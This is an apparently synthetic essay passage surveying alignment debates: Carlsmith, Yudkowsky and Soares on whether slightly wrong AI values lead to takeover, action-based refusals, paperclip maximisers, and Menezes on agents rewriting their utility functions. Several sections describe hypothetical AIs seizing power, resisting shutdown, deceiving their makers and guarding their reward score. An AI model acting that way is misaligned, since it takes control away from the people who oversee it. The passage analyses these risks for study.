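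Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he points out that the argument applies however small the difference in values is, so its supporters have to explain why it applies to AIs and not to other people. They can reply that an AI's values may differ from ours much more than any two people's values do. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how large the difference is.

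People can also live with others whose values differ from theirs, because nobody has complete power. A man who would make a terrible dictator may be a good neighbour, since he has to trade with people, obey the law and keep their trust. Soares describes a similar hope for AI, in which other intelligent creatures treat an AI better if they can understand and trust it. On this view, the same pressures gave people much of their honesty and fairness, and might do the same for an AI. Soares thinks this is wishful thinking about where human kindness comes from. Carlsmith sees no very strong explanation of why a balance of power would solve the problem, but suspects the idea may have some merit. A balance of power would probably work best while AIs still needed something from people.

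Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that humans keep monkeys around, although getting rid of them might serve human aims better. Many people would be sad to lose monkeys, but people have also cut down much of the forest that monkeys live in, without hating monkeys. The example shows that weak concern for others can prevent their complete destruction, but it is poor evidence that they will do well.

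A cooperative motive might be a better target than a full set of human values. If an AI cares how things go by people's own standards, its makers don't have to list those standards in advance, and it could leave people free to disagree about art or religion. But it has to be the right kind of kindness, because an AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences might find it easiest to change those preferences. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also describes what code would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem.

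### Choosing actions instead of futures

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts much of the argument about extremes. He grants that if an AI optimises the whole future as hard as it can for values that aren't exactly right, people may find the result almost worthless. But he doesn't think developers need to build an AI they would trust to do this. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he argues that this requires much less precision.

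Such refusals concern actions rather than outcomes. An honest person refuses to tell a particular lie, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or even the number they will tell in their lifetime. An AI could similarly rule out any action that resists being switched off before choosing among the rest.

Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image network: recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs and producing the most cat-like image possible. A network with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats well, because it only has to get ordinary photographs right. But when it produces an image, it searches for whatever best fits its concept, so any oddity can dominate the image. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats.

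He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. For example, it might count a surprise party as a lie. This AI would sometimes behave strangely, but that doesn't mean it would deceive its makers to take over. People's concepts of honesty differ too, and we still trust some of them with our house keys. There is an argument that slightly wrong long-term goals usually lead to catastrophe, but Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a comparable one for slightly wrong rules of this kind.

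But developers also want AIs to pursue ambitious goals, such as making a company profitable over ten years, and Carlsmith recognises that these goals work against the refusals. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take control without lying. A large enough prize may outweigh a dislike of lying that is too weak, while one that is too strong may make the AI so cautious about saying something false that it is useless. A commenter on the essay expects the refusals to be shallow, because training mainly rewards finishing tasks, and a person who tells an AI to stop is an obstacle to finishing.

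Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs much smarter than people. He hopes that less capable AIs, with fewer ways to seize power, will follow instructions well enough to help find a better method. We can learn little about this plan from the human case, because nobody designed people to follow instructions.

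### Would an AI fill the world with paperclips?

In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole solar system into them. People don't fill the world with copies of themselves, so it might seem unlikely that an AI would fill it with paperclips.

The main reason people don't fill the world with copies of themselves is that they don't want to. Their behaviour shows that an agent need not maximise what it was selected for, but it doesn't show that an agent won't maximise what it wants. People do want food and houses, and they have turned a large part of the world's habitable land into farms and cities to get them.

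A better reason to doubt the paperclip story is that people want many things and can get enough of most of them. Hunger fades after a meal because eating more would soon have stopped helping our ancestors. Someone who is full can then rest, see friends or look after a child. Selection favoured animals whose hunger faded, because one that only ever ate would have left few descendants. The wish for status is harder to satisfy, since there is usually somebody to overtake, but even ambitious people stop pursuing it when they need sleep.

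An agent with one explicit goal, such as maximising the number of paperclips, has no such limits. By its standard, more paperclips are always better, and it does everything else, such as repairing its factory, in order to make more. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a less fanciful example when setting out the argument it disputes. An AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for some time before gathering enough influence to pursue revenue in disastrous ways.

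Developers don't write goals into today's neural networks in this way, so a trained agent may end up with many wants, as people did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having many wants wouldn't help much, because a large mixture of preferences probably includes at least one that is open-ended, and an AI with such a preference can always use more matter and energy. Suppose an agent has nine wants that each take 10 units of resources to satisfy, and a tenth that it can never satisfy. It satisfies the nine first, using 90 units, and then puts any remaining resources toward the tenth.

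| Total resources | Share for the nine limited wants | Share for the unlimited want |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 units | 9% | 91% |
| 1 million units | 0.009% | 99.991% |

With few resources, the agent seems to have balanced tastes. With many, it looks like a maximiser, although its wants haven't changed.

The same table is partly reassuring, because the nine limited wants are fully satisfied in every row. If one of them is that people should live comfortably, the agent can give people what they need using a tiny share of the total. This fails if pursuing the unlimited want interferes with the limited ones, for example if the agent's factories make the air unbreathable.

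Carlsmith doubts both steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. An AI may not have many different wants, and one open-ended want need not decide what it does. Trying to seize power has drawbacks, since the AI may dislike the methods it would have to use or fear what happens if it fails. A faint wish for more resources would lead it to try only if taking them had almost no drawbacks. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* adds that the unintended wants of AIs may take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one, provided they haven't caught it behaving dangerously.

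### Could an agent rewrite its goal and stop?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence would fill the world with nothing at all. His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered blocks on a grid of nine squares. The agent's utility function gives it

u = 100 − n if the blocks are in order, and −n otherwise

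where n is the number of steps so far. In his example the agent can solve the puzzle in two steps, for a utility of 98. Now suppose it can also change its own utility function. It could replace the function with one that always equals infinity, whatever the blocks look like. No solution to the puzzle can beat that, so the agent makes the change and never moves another block.

Menezes thinks evolved agents avoid this outcome because selection removes variants of their drives that don't lead to survival and reproduction. An animal that could make itself content without eating would soon die. He therefore expects evolved superintelligences to put their own persistence first and be dangerous to people, and designed ones to become inert eventually. He also concludes that protecting a designed agent's utility function makes it more dangerous, because the agent then stays active longer and might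 start an evolutionary process.

His conclusion depends on which function the agent uses to judge the change. The change is worth infinity by the new function, but the agent still has the old function when it decides. If changing the function takes one step and leaves the blocks out of order, the old function gives the result −1, compared with 98 for solving the puzzle. An agent that wants the blocks in order will therefore solve the puzzle, and it has a reason to protect its utility function from changes. People who refuse to press Pope's reward button make a similar choice.

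Menezes's argument works better for an agent that wants a high score for its own sake, and some trained models do seem to pursue their score. But such an agent would become inert only if it stopped caring about the future once it had a high score. If it wanted the score to stay high, it would have a reason to guard the computer that stored the score and to stop anyone from switching that computer off.
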